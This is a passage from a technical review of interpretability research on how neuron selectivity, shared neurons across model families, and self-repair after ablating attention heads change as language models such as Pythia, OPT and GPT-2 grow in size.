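In toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues, the most important features tend to get their own neurons or dimensions, while rarer ones end up in superposition. With more neurons available, some features that shared neurons in a small model should get their own in a large one.

The quantization model of scaling, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts which features these will be. As Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, models learn features in order of how much each one reduces the loss, and larger models get further down the list, to rarer features. If recognising code in the Go programming language is too far down the list for a small model to dedicate a neuron to it, a larger model may have one.

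Coarse neurons should also split. A special case can't occur more often than the general one, so it usually comes later in the order. A small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, a feature that Gurnee and colleagues call ALL_CAPS. A larger model has room for separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. These help more with predicting the next word, because different words follow an abbreviation and a shout. Once the model has them, it has less use for a neuron that covers all capitals. (Sparse autoencoders split features in a similar way when researchers give them larger dictionaries.)

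Splitting makes each neuron more selective, but it leaves no single neuron that responds to every word in capitals. Features near the top of the order, which even small models represent well, need not change. The theory therefore allows one neuron's match to a given feature to improve, worsen or stay the same as models grow. To test the theory, researchers would have to say in advance where the feature comes in the order.

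### Probing Pythia with a few neurons at a time

Gurnee and colleagues looked for such changes in seven Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B parameters. They used more than 100 features, including the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people. For each feature they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a layer's activations whether the input has the feature. A probe with k neurons answers yes if

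b + Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ > 0,

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, training sets b and the weights wᵢ, and at most k of the weights are non-zero. They began with 256 neurons, kept those with the largest weights, retrained the probe and repeated this until one neuron remained. If the probe with one neuron does almost as well as the probe with 256, that neuron is nearly enough to identify the feature.

On average, probes needed fewer neurons to identify a feature in larger models. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to identify from a few neurons as the models grew, while parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. For some of the simplest features of the text, probes seemed to need the fewest neurons in the smallest models. Some individual features gained a dedicated neuron with scale, others seemed to split, and many stayed the same or varied without a clear pattern.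 Gurnee and colleagues use the feature ALL_CAPS to illustrate splitting. If it split, a single neuron would identify it less well in the larger model.

The average improvement may partly reflect the larger number of candidates, because Gurnee and colleagues report the best layer for each feature, and Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers to choose from while Pythia-70M has 6. More importantly, the number of neurons a probe needs doesn't show how selective those neurons are. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for particular sports that together identify athletes, with only one active for any given athlete. They also found three neurons in an early layer that together identify the phrase "social security" almost perfectly, although each also responds to many unrelated phrases. A probe needs several neurons in both cases, but the sport neurons are narrower than the feature they identify, while the "social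 security" neurons are much broader.

The ablation results differ from the probing results. In the 70M model, setting a single neuron that responds to French text to zero raised the loss on French sequences by 8% on average. In the 6.9B model, which has about 43 times as many neurons, ablating one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%, an effect 40 times smaller. Ablating neurons that respond to a particular context generally did little harm outside that context, so their effects were specific as well as their responses. The larger model may spread its processing of French over many more components, or other components may compensate for the ablated neuron. The probe wouldn't reveal either, because the best French neuron gets the same score whether it is the only one or one of ten equally good ones.

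### Dead neurons and token detectors in OPT

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) covers a wider range of sizes, using OPT models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. OPT's activation function, ReLU, outputs exactly zero for negative inputs, so each neuron is either on or off for a given token. Voita and colleagues ran over 20 million tokens of varied text through the models and found many neurons that never came on, which they call dead. In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of neurons were dead. Larger models generally had more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons came on less often. Dead neurons occurred only in the first half of each model.

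A neuron that stays off for 20 million tokens may be extremely selective, responding only to a very rare pattern, or it may be wasted capacity, unable to activate at all. Voita and colleagues couldn't tell which, so the number of dead neurons is weak evidence about selectivity.

Their token detectors are better evidence. A neuron counts as a token detector if it activates at least 95% of the time when one of a few tokens is present, and if at least 95% of its activations are on those tokens. Most detectors respond to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. Larger models had more of them, and the 66B model had 5,351, about 0.2% of its 2.4 million neurons. The gap between large and small models was even wider for neurons that detect sequences of two or three tokens.

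Some of the trend could arise because the neurons rarely activate. If a neuron activates only four times in the whole dataset, at most four different tokens can account for its activity, however mixed its function is. The first condition guards against this, because a neuron with a mixed function would usually not activate on most occurrences of any one token.

In the 66B model, the token-detecting neurons in any single layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, but those in all the layers together covered over 10,000, because each layer mostly detected tokens that the layers below it did not. Each of these neurons is highly selective, but together they are spread over half the depth of the network. Over 80% of them also write to the residual stream in a direction that makes the token they detect less likely to be the next output. Voita and colleagues inferred this from the weights and didn't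 ablate the neurons, so the study shows little about how much the model depends on them.

Position neurons, by contrast, were less selective in larger models. In the second layer of the 125M model, ten neurons each activated only at certain positions in the text, and together they covered every position. This alternating pattern was the most common type among position neurons in models below 6.7B parameters. Larger models had no neurons of this type, and their position neurons had broader patterns, such as a gradual change over the length of the text.

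The 350M model didn't fit the trends for dead neurons or detectors. It had no dead neurons, and those it had responded to a wide range of tokens. Its developers had placed a normalisation step after each block instead of before it, so a small design change can matter more than a large difference in size. Design may also explain why the two studies disagree about early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that Pythia's early neurons respond to many unrelated phrases, while Voita and colleagues found many dedicated detectors in OPT's. OPT uses ReLU, while Pythia uses a smoother activation function. The studies also defined a selective neuron differently.

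### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

Gurnee and colleagues could only find neurons for features that they had thought to test. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, avoided this by looking for neurons that respond to the same text in separately trained models. Such neurons are more likely to reflect something in the language than an accident of one training run. Dravid and colleagues call them Rosetta neurons and find them in four steps:

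1. They run about 10 million tokens of the same text through two models of similar size.
2. Because the models split text into tokens differently, they average each neuron's activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models share.
3. They calculate the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other.
4. They keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's closest match.

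The correlation between neuron u in one model and neuron v in the other is

sim(u, v) = (1/T) Σₜ [(uₜ − μᵤ)/σᵤ] × [(vₜ − μᵥ)/σᵥ],

where T is the number of stretches of text, uₜ and vₜ are the neurons' activations on stretch t, and μ and σ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can qualify with a weak one if neither has a better partner.

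Repeating this with progressively larger models gives a curve for each pair of families. For trios of families, they counted only the neurons in one model that had a match in both of the others.

| Families | Points on the curve | Smallest models | Largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, OPT | 6 | 160M, 125M | 12B, 13B |
| OPT, Qwen2.5 | 5 | 1.3B, 1.5B | 30B, 32B |
| Pythia, OPT, Qwen2.5 | 4 | 1.4B, 1.3B, 1.5B | 12B, 13B, 14B |
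| Pythia, GPT-2 | 3 | 160M, 124M | 1.4B, 1.5B |
| Pythia, OPT, GPT-2 | 3 | 160M, 125M, 124M | 1.4B, 1.3B, 1.5B |

On every curve, the number of shared neurons R followed a power law,

R = c xᵅ,

where x is the average number of neurons in the matched models. The constant c depends on the families, and the exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Since α is below 1, larger models have more shared neurons, but these make up a smaller fraction of the total.

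The models range from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a fiftyfold increase. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of shared neurons grows by a factor of 50^0.6, or about 10.5, so their share falls to 10.5/50, or about a fifth of what it was. If 4,000 of a small model's 40,000 neurons were shared (10%), the large model would have about 42,000 shared neurons, or 2.1% of its total. The number of neurons without a match would grow from 36,000 to almost 2 million.

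| Exponent | Growth in shared neurons with 50 times more neurons | Share, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1 times | 14% |
| 0.6 | 10.5 times | 21% |
| 0.7 | 15.5 times | 31% |

The fits have an R² of around 0.99, but that is easy to achieve with three to six points that rise steadily. No single curve covers the whole range. The longest, for Pythia and OPT, covers about a twentyfold increase in neurons, and only the curve for OPT and Qwen2.5 reaches 30 billion parameters. Still, the exponents are similar for different pairs of families, and Dravid and colleagues found about the same range of exponents in image models of up to 5 billion parameters. DINOv3, a recent family of image models, showed no steady increase, which they suspect is due to extra constraints in its training.

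Larger models have more possible pairs of neurons, so the number of matches could rise even if the models had nothing in common. Dravid and colleagues ran two controls to test this. They first matched untrained networks with random weights, and found very few matches and no trend with size. They then matched trained models but shuffled the text positions of one, so that they compared activations on unrelated pieces of text. This left only about 20 to 100 matches, again with no trend. The growth in shared neurons therefore depends on both models having learned to respond to the same text.

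Redundancy makes the falling share harder to interpret. If a large model has three copies of a neuron, only one can be the closest match of a neuron in the other model, and the other two count as not shared. A model with more spare copies would therefore seem to share a smaller proportion of its neurons. Dravid and colleagues also tried a looser rule that accepts a pair if each neuron is among the other's k closest matches. This found more pairs, but the exponents stayed within a narrow range below 1, so a few extra copies of each neuron probably don't explain the falling share.

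### A selective minority and a growing rest

Dravid and colleagues next measured the selectivity of shared neurons and of all the others. In language models, they used what a neuron writes to the output. For each word or fragment v in the vocabulary, they calculated the cosine similarity cᵥ between the neuron's output weights and the direction that raises the logit of v. They then took the excess kurtosis of these similarities,

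K = average of ((cᵥ − c̄)/σ)⁴ − 3,

where c̄ is the mean similarity and σ the standard deviation. K is zero if the similarities follow a bell curve, and large if a few tokens stand out. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, five tokens that lie ten standard deviations above the rest add about 1 to K.

In Pythia, the average K of shared neurons rose with model size, while the average for other neurons fell and stayed near zero. In OPT and Qwen2.5, K also rose for shared neurons and was near zero for the rest. Dravid and colleagues call this divergence the neuron polarization effect.

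K measures the range of tokens that a neuron promotes or suppresses, which may differ from the range of inputs it responds to. A neuron that activates only in French text and slightly promotes thousands of French words could have a K near zero and still be very selective. A low K in most neurons therefore doesn't show that they respond to unrelated inputs.

To measure selectivity in image models, Dravid and colleagues showed the language model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each neuron most strongly, with maps of where the neuron was active, and had it judge whether one visual feature explained them all. As model size increased, the proportion of neurons judged to have a single feature rose among shared neurons and fell among the others. This method can miss a neuron's other functions because it ignores weaker activations. For example, Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in Pythia-70M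 that responds to many unrelated phrases, which its top 20 examples would not reveal.

Shared neurons in larger models also respond to more specialised text. For each shared neuron in Pythia, Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that activated it most and sorted them by type. They then scored each type by dividing its share of these passages by its share of all the text. Code makes up 12% of the text, so if 24% of the top passages were code, its score would be 2. As the models grew, the scores for code and mathematics rose, while those for general prose and conversation fell. Random samples of other neurons showed no such shift. All Pythia models learned from the same text, so differences in training data don't explain the shift. The results were similar in Qwen2.5. The mathematics text all came from one collection of generated exercises, so that result may not extend to mathematical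 writing in general.

One shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B is highly selective for JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues chose it because the passages that activated it most in ordinary training text were JavaScript. They then used its average activation to identify JavaScript functions in a separate collection of code in six programming languages, of which about 6% was JavaScript. This gave an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. A JavaScript neuron chosen in the same way from the same layer, but without a match in the other model, scored 0.09, hardly better than the 0.06 for random selection.

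This comparison involves just two neurons in one model, so it shows that very selective neurons exist but not that they are more common in larger models. Dravid and colleagues didn't ablate the JavaScript neuron to test whether Pythia could write JavaScript without it. In the French example, one neuron's effect on the loss shrank with model size, and the effects of shared neurons could shrink too, even as they become more selective.

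### How limited capacity could produce the divergence

Dravid and colleagues explain both the power law and the polarization with a mathematical model. It ranks features by importance, so that feature r has importance

wᵣ ∝ r^(−β), with β > 1.

Each feature has an isolation score sᵣ. In the neuron that represents feature r most cleanly, this is the variance due to the feature divided by the variance due to everything else. At a score of 9, the feature accounts for 90% of the neuron's variance. A network with N neurons then divides its capacity between features by solving

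maximise Σᵣ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN,

where κ is a constant. The logarithm gives diminishing returns, since cleaning up a badly mixed signal helps more than further cleaning an already clear one. The budget is proportional to N because the total variance of the activations grows with the number of neurons.

At the best allocation, a little more isolation is worth the same for every feature that has any, so wᵣ/(1 + sᵣ) must be equal for all of them. This gives

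sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above r₀, and sᵣ = 0 for the rest.

If we substitute these scores into the budget, r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β) in large networks. A feature produces a shared neuron if its score reaches a threshold τ, as all features up to rank r₀/(1 + τ)^(1/β) do. The number of shared neurons therefore also grows as N^(1/β). An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7.

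For example, if β = 2, the threshold is 3 and r₀ = 100, then feature 10 has a score of 99, feature 50 has 3 and feature 100 has 0, so 50 features produce shared neurons. With four times as many neurons, r₀ doubles to 200, and the three scores rise to 399, 15 and 3, so 100 features produce shared neurons. The number of shared neurons only doubles when the total quadruples because most of the new capacity goes into making important features cleaner.

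The remaining features are still in superposition in the other neurons, which have also roughly quadrupled in number. The isolation of these features grows only as fast as the number of shared neurons, so the average per neuron falls. With an exponent of 0.6 and 50 times more neurons, average isolation would rise almost fivefold in the shared neurons and fall to about a fifth in the rest.

This account shows how a minority of neurons can become more selective while most do not, even though all of them follow the same rules. Its agreement with the measured exponents is weak support, because nobody has measured β independently and, for any exponent below 1, some β above 1 will fit. The model also assumes that networks of every size have more features than neurons, and it describes an ideal division of capacity that training may not reach. The polarization is a more useful prediction because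 it doesn't follow from the power law alone. However, K and the image judgements measure isolation only indirectly, so they can test the direction of the change but not its rate.

### Whether the matching picks clean neurons

One possible objection is that shared neurons are selective because of how Dravid and colleagues find them. A neuron that responds mainly to one feature will correlate well with its counterpart in another model, while a neuron that mixes many features will correlate poorly unless the other model happens to mix them in the same way. Their own model makes this explicit. If a feature has isolation scores s and s′ in two models, the correlation between its neurons is

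1 / √((1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s′)).

The correlation is 0.5 when both scores are 1 and 0.9 when both are 9. Selecting neurons by correlation therefore also selects the cleaner ones, so a gap between shared neurons and the rest is expected at any one model size.

The tests on untrained networks and shuffled text show that matching doesn't produce a growing number of pairs by chance, but they don't answer this objection. Untrained neurons haven't learned any features to isolate or mix, and shuffling removes the correlations through which the selection would work. Dravid and colleagues also recovered the predicted pattern from artificial activations, but they had built that pattern into the data. This shows that matching can find clean neurons when they exist, but not that real models contain more of them as they get larger.

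The selection could even explain why the selectivity of shared neurons rises with size. Suppose that selectivity follows the same bell curve in a small and a large model, and that matching picks the most selective neurons in each. The top 10% in the small model would average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the top 2% in the large model would average 2.4. The shared neurons would seem to have become more selective, although the distribution hadn't changed.

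However, stricter selection should also make the unmatched neurons seem slightly more selective in the large model, because removing the top 10% of neurons lowers the average of the rest by about 0.2 standard deviations, while removing the top 2% lowers it by only 0.05. In Pythia and the image models, the unmatched neurons became less selective, so stricter selection can't be the whole explanation. None of the other checks counts against the objection. The rise among shared neurons could still be partly due to selection, and comparing the most selective 2% of all neurons at each size, whether or not they have a match, would show how much.

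### Neurons for rare words

These measures of selectivity all use a neuron's activations or weights, but ablation can identify specialised neurons by their effect on the output. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) replaced the activation of each neuron in the last MLP block of Pythia-410M with its average and measured how much the loss on uncommon words changed. About 1.7% of the neurons in the block, or roughly 70, had a much larger effect than the rest. The effects of the next 11% or so followed a power law of rank, and those of the top neurons were larger than that power law predicts. The effects of the remaining 87% fell off faster than the power law.

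*Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) extended the analysis to larger Pythia and GPT-2 models. About 1% of neurons stood out in this way for rare tokens and none did for common ones, which suggests that these neurons have a causal effect specific to rare tokens. A stricter test would be to ablate the neurons found with rare tokens and measure how much the model's predictions of common tokens worsen.

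The table compares these neurons with random groups of the same size. The first measure is the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in a group's activations, divided by the number of neurons. A lower value means the neurons tend to vary together. The second, modularity, is higher if the neurons form separate clusters whose members are active together.

| Model | Directions per neuron, rare-token neurons | Directions per neuron, random | Modularity, rare-token neurons | Modularity, random |
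|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.0B | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 774M | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons work together but are scattered through the block instead of forming a module. They also found no attention heads dedicated to passing information to these neurons, since ablating the most influential head changed the neurons' activations no more than ablating a random one. On this reading, the model's handling of rare tokens is specialised, in that few neurons have a large effect, but also distributed, in that those neurons are scattered.

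The evidence for scattering is weak. In all five models, modularity is higher than in the random groups, and in Pythia it is about twice as high. The researchers discount this because the difference is statistically significant only in Pythia-2.8B, but a non-significant difference doesn't show that there are no clusters. They also examined only the last MLP block, so the results can't show whether specialised neurons are spread over the whole network.

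Liu and colleagues say that specialisation becomes stronger with model size. The table offers some support. From the smallest to the largest model, the gap in directions per neuron between rare-token and random neurons widens from 0.09 to 0.17 in Pythia and from 0.05 to 0.09 in GPT-2. The gap in modularity narrows, from 0.22 to 0.16 in Pythia and from 0.12 to 0.09 in GPT-2. Rare-token neurons in larger models may therefore be more coordinated as a group and less divided into clusters, but three sizes of one family and two of another are too few to establish a trend.

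## Backup components and self-repair across model sizes

Ablating a single French neuron did much less damage in Pythia-6.9B than in Pythia-70M, possibly because other components in the larger model compensated for the loss. On the IOI task, however, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller Pythia models compensated better than larger ones, even though larger models have more components that could serve as backups. After equal damage, the smaller models recovered fully, while the larger ones recovered less than half of what they had lost.

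### Three ways to survive the loss of a component

Redundancy means that several components can do the same job. Self-repair is the change in the remaining components that offsets part of the damage after an ablation. A model can have either one without the other. Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 4, and a researcher ablates a head that contributes 2 of it. The table shows what happens if the model also has an idle copy of the head, a backup, or a head that suppresses the answer.

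| Other component | Its contribution before | Its contribution after | Logit difference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle copy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Backup | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Suppressing head | −2 | −0.5 | 3.5 |

The idle copy is idle in the sense that the model would get the answer right without it. If the first head fails, the copy keeps "Mary" ahead of "John", but it can't restore the lost logits because its own output doesn't change. The backup does little until the first head fails and then takes over. The suppressing head normally lowers the answer's logit, and it lowers it less when that logit is already lower.

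Only the first two are forms of redundancy, because the suppressing head never performs the missing head's function. But the backup and the suppressing head leave the same logit difference, so researchers have to measure each component's contribution to tell them apart.

### Backup name movers in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues discovered backups while checking that they had found every name mover in GPT-2 small. They ablated all three known name movers at once, and the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Other heads had started to write "Mary" to the output. Wang and colleagues picked the eight with the largest direct effect after the ablation and called them backup name movers. Only four of the eight behaved much like name movers in the intact model. Of the other four, two copied both names equally and two mainly copied "John".

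Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment and tracked where the logits came from. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 and raised the direct contribution of the eight backups from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise caused the recovery, they ablated the name movers again but froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the backups had removed their gain of 1.11, so other components presumably made up about half of it.

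A circuit search on the intact model can miss backups. If a head does nothing until another head fails, ablating it alone has no effect, just as if it had no role in the task. Gong and colleagues therefore measured each head's effect twice:

score = effect of ablating the head without the name movers − effect of ablating it with them in place.

With this score, one of the eight backups ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The figure was 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 58% for EAP-IG, where chance is 50%. Tigges and colleagues counted nodes in Pythia by running EAP-IG on intact models, so their counts probably omit many backups, and the share omitted could change with model size.

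### Suppression that eases off

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained a second kind of self-repair by studying one of GPT-2 small's negative name movers on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the first "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

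In IOI sentences, the same mechanism works against the right answer. The name movers predict "Mary", "Mary" is already in the text, and the head lowers its logit. Ablating the name movers removes the prediction that triggers the suppression, so the head subtracts less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the recovery each later head c explained as

share of self-repair = (yᶜ − xᶜ) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ),

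where x is a head's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation and y its contribution afterwards. The two negative name movers together explained 39%. A large part of the first known case of self-repair was therefore not redundancy at all.

When a name mover predicts a name, the negative heads attend to that name more, while the backups attend to it less. Without the name movers, the backups attend more to "Mary" and copy it.

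### The Hydra effect in a 7B model

These results come from a model with 124 million parameters. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, which they called the Hydra effect.

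Late MLP blocks also helped compensate. In the intact model they reduced the logit of the most likely answer, and they reduced it less once the ablation had weakened that answer, much like the suppressing heads in GPT-2 small. For ablations in the middle layers, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. The attention layers did more of the compensating after ablations in early layers, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from the MLP blocks.

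Wang and colleagues suggested that models develop backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. Chinchilla's developers didn't use dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues' 70% figure can't show whether model size affects self-repair. They studied only one model and removed whole layers, while the GPT-2 experiments removed three heads on a different task.

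### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in models from several families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, while the models read ordinary text. For each head they calculated

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution to it.

If an attention head contributes 0.5 to a token's logit and ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair in many later-layer heads across model families and sizes, but describes no trend with size. Self-repair rarely restored the head's full contribution, and the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. For some tokens, the model did better without the head.

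Part of the repair happens without any other component responding. Before computing the logits, a model divides the final residual stream by its size, a step called layer normalisation. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up what remains. If the stream shrinks by 2%, a gap of 10 logits between two tokens widens by about 0.2. On tokens where a head mattered most, normalisation made up for about 30% of its direct contribution, although Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication. Setting a head's output to zero can shrink the stream more than other ablations do. In Pythia-160M, zeroing one head in the last attention layer sometimes raised the logit the head had been supporting.

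They also traced repair to a few neurons in the last MLP block that normally lower the correct token's logit but lower it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of 11,008 neurons often made up for 10% of a head's contribution. The helpful neurons change from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Rushing and Nanda speculate that many heads in different layers can do the same job, and that the first to receive the signal does it and marks it as done. If that head is missing, the signal stays in the residual stream and a later head responds to it. They found that GPT-2 small's backup heads move names in other texts, which fits this account. However, they noticed no self-repair for previous-token and induction heads, which agrees with Xu's finding that ablating a few induction heads almost destroys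 induction. If the account is right, a deeper model should have more later heads that can take over, and so should repair more.

### Equal damage in six Pythia models

Gupta and colleagues tested six Pythia models from 410M to 12B parameters on IOI. All of them preferred the right name at least 99% of the time, so they could all do the task. In each model, the researchers ranked the retrieval heads, which here copy the name from the prompt, by their direct contribution to the logit difference. They then set the outputs of the top heads to zero and split the result into parts:

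H = D − R − B − N.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| H, harm | How far the logit difference falls |
| D, deficit | The direct contribution that the ablated heads no longer make |
| R, release | How much less the copy-suppression heads subtract |
| B, backup response | The net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP blocks |
| N, normalisation | The rest of the change, mainly from the rescaling of the final stream |

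The equation holds by definition, because the logit difference is the sum of the components' contributions plus a remainder, and N is the change in that remainder. Total repair is D − H, or R + B + N. For example, when Gupta and colleagues ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, total repair was 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 was release (R), 0.51 was backup response (B) and 0.14 was normalisation (N). The copy-suppression heads had been subtracting 0.41 logits before the ablation, so their suppression fell by about three quarters.

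Ablating ten heads damages some models more than others. The ten strongest heads contributed between 1.3 and 3.7 logits across Pythia models. The researchers therefore interpolated between ablations of different numbers of heads to estimate the harm at a deficit of exactly 0.5 logits.

| At a deficit of 0.5 logits (approx.) | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Released suppression | 0.37 | 0.05 |
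| Backup response and normalisation | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Total repair | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Harm | −0.05 | 0.38 |

In the 410M model, self-repair more than made up for the loss, so the logit difference ended slightly above where it started. In the 12B model, self-repair recovered about a quarter of the 0.5 logits lost, leaving a net loss of 0.38. Most of this difference between the models comes from copy suppression. The copy-suppression heads in the intact 410M model subtract about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the final logit difference, so the logit difference can rise a lot when they suppress less. In the 12B model they subtract only 0.2 logits.

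This seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found that copy-suppression heads help Pythia on IOI. The two studies used different tests to choose the heads, so they may not have measured the same ones.

### A step between 1.4B and 2.8B

Gupta and colleagues ran a second experiment on 2,000 new prompts. They fixed the ablations in advance to produce a deficit of about 0.8 logits in each model. The table shows how much of the backup response came from attention heads and how much came from MLP blocks.

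| Model | Attention heads | Deficit | Release | Backup, attention | Backup, MLP | Normalisation | Harm | Harm as share of deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 384 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −8% |
| 1.0B | 128 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 | −28% |
| 1.4B | 384 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −4% |
| 2.8B | 1,024 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 54% |
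| 6.9B | 1,024 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 68% |
| 12B | 1,440 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 68% |

The three smaller models repaired all the damage, while the three larger ones left more than half of it unrepaired. Repair seems to drop abruptly between 1.4B and 2.8B rather than decline gradually with size. Release accounted for most of the repair in the 410M model but none in the 1.0B and 1.4B models, where other attention heads compensated. Release was higher in each of the three larger models than in those two, so at this deficit it doesn't fall steadily with size. The attention response, however, fell sharply, from 0.75 logits at 1.4B to 0.09 at 2.8B.

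The share of damage that remains follows the number of heads at least as closely as the number of parameters. The 1.0B model has the fewest heads and repaired the most. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same layout, and their shares are within five percentage points of each other, although the 1.4B model has over three times as many parameters. This could be a coincidence, because there is only one trained model per size, and Gupta and colleagues' confidence intervals describe variation between prompts, not between training runs.

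### Backups in the larger models

The larger models still have backups. To find them, Gupta and colleagues selected the smallest set of heads that provided 90% of the positive attention response. They then fixed those heads' outputs to their values in the intact model and repeated the ablation.

| Model | Backup heads selected | Share of all heads | Extra harm when frozen (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
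| 410M | 9 | 2.3% | 0.15 |
| 1.0B | 1 | 0.8% | 0.10 |
| 1.4B | 14 | 3.6% | 0.38 |
| 2.8B | 19 | 1.9% | 0.84 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 3.1% | 0.11 |
| 12B | 34 | 2.4% | 0.30 |

The number of backup heads rises from nine in the 410M model to 34 in the 12B model, but their share of all heads hardly changes. The larger models therefore distribute backup work across more heads, but across about the same fraction of them. The counts of retrieval heads suggested the same pattern.

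In the 12B model, freezing the backups caused a loss of 0.30 logits, although the net attention response had been only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues raise the possibility, which they haven't tested, that some heads helped after the damage while others got worse, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

The 1.0B model shows the reverse. One head provided nearly all of the positive response, and the net response was 1.11 logits, yet freezing that head caused a harm of only 0.10. When the researchers also froze the two copy-suppression heads, the harm rose to 0.82, about the whole deficit. The suppressing heads had apparently compensated for the frozen backup head. One form of repair can therefore hide another, so freezing a single group of heads may understate that group's importance.

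### OPT, rounded weights and pruned heads

Gupta and colleagues checked part of the result in four OPT models from 125M to 6.7B parameters. With an initial deficit of 0.5 logits, the deficit remaining after release grew with model size. In the 6.7B model it slightly exceeded 0.5 logits, so the copy-suppression heads had increased the deficit. This confirms the trend in release but not the trend in final harm, which also depends on the backups and normalisation.

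The researchers did measure final harm in both families when they quantized the retrieval heads. They rounded the heads' weights to 4-bit numbers, which damages the heads without switching them off. From the smallest to the largest model, harm rose from 55% to 91% of the deficit in Pythia and from 41% to 98% in OPT. The increase in Pythia was uneven, and the 1.4B and 2.8B models never reached the intended deficit of 0.5 logits.

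In a third test, they switched off half of the attention heads in each Pythia model, chosen at random except that they always spared the copy-suppression heads. When the heads switched off included many of the top ten retrieval heads, repair was positive in every model but decreased with size. For typical choices, repair was close to zero and showed no trend. This test is harder to interpret because removing half the heads also removes many potential backups.

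### Why less repair need not mean fewer spares

On IOI, larger Pythia models are less robust to the loss of a few important heads, at least as measured by the logit difference. This is evidence against the expectation that larger models are more robust. However, more heads compensated for the loss as model size increased, so the result doesn't show that larger models have fewer components that can replace the lost heads.

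The deficit counts only what the ablated heads add directly to the logits. If some of these heads also pass information to later heads, ablating them makes the later heads worse, and that loss is subtracted from the measured backup response. A small net response could therefore come from weak backups, or from strong backups combined with more indirect damage. The freezing experiment favours the second explanation for the 12B model. That model has 36 layers, compared with 24 in the 410M model, so it has more later components that could depend on a retrieval head.

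Zeroing the heads may also distort the comparison. Its effect on the final normalisation is accounted for separately and is too small to explain the contrast. Excluding it, harm in the second experiment would be 0.05 logits at 410M and 0.63 at 12B. But later heads may also react to the loss of a head's average output, and that reaction would be counted as backup. The quantization test avoids this problem and still shows more harm in the largest models. In that test, however, 55% of the damage at 410M goes unrepaired, so the complete recovery seen at that size may depend on switching heads off entirely. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages, as Wang and colleagues did, would be a useful check.

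The same deficit can also matter more in one model than in another, because the logit difference in the intact models ranges from 3.95 to 5.05. This can't explain the contrast between the models at the two ends, whose intact values are 4.31 and 4.32. A deficit of 0.5 logits is mild in both. In the 12B model, the damage lowers the logit difference to about 3.94, so "Mary" goes from being about 75 times as probable as "John" to about 51 times. Calling the model "brittle" overstates the damage, since it still gets the answer right by a wide margin.

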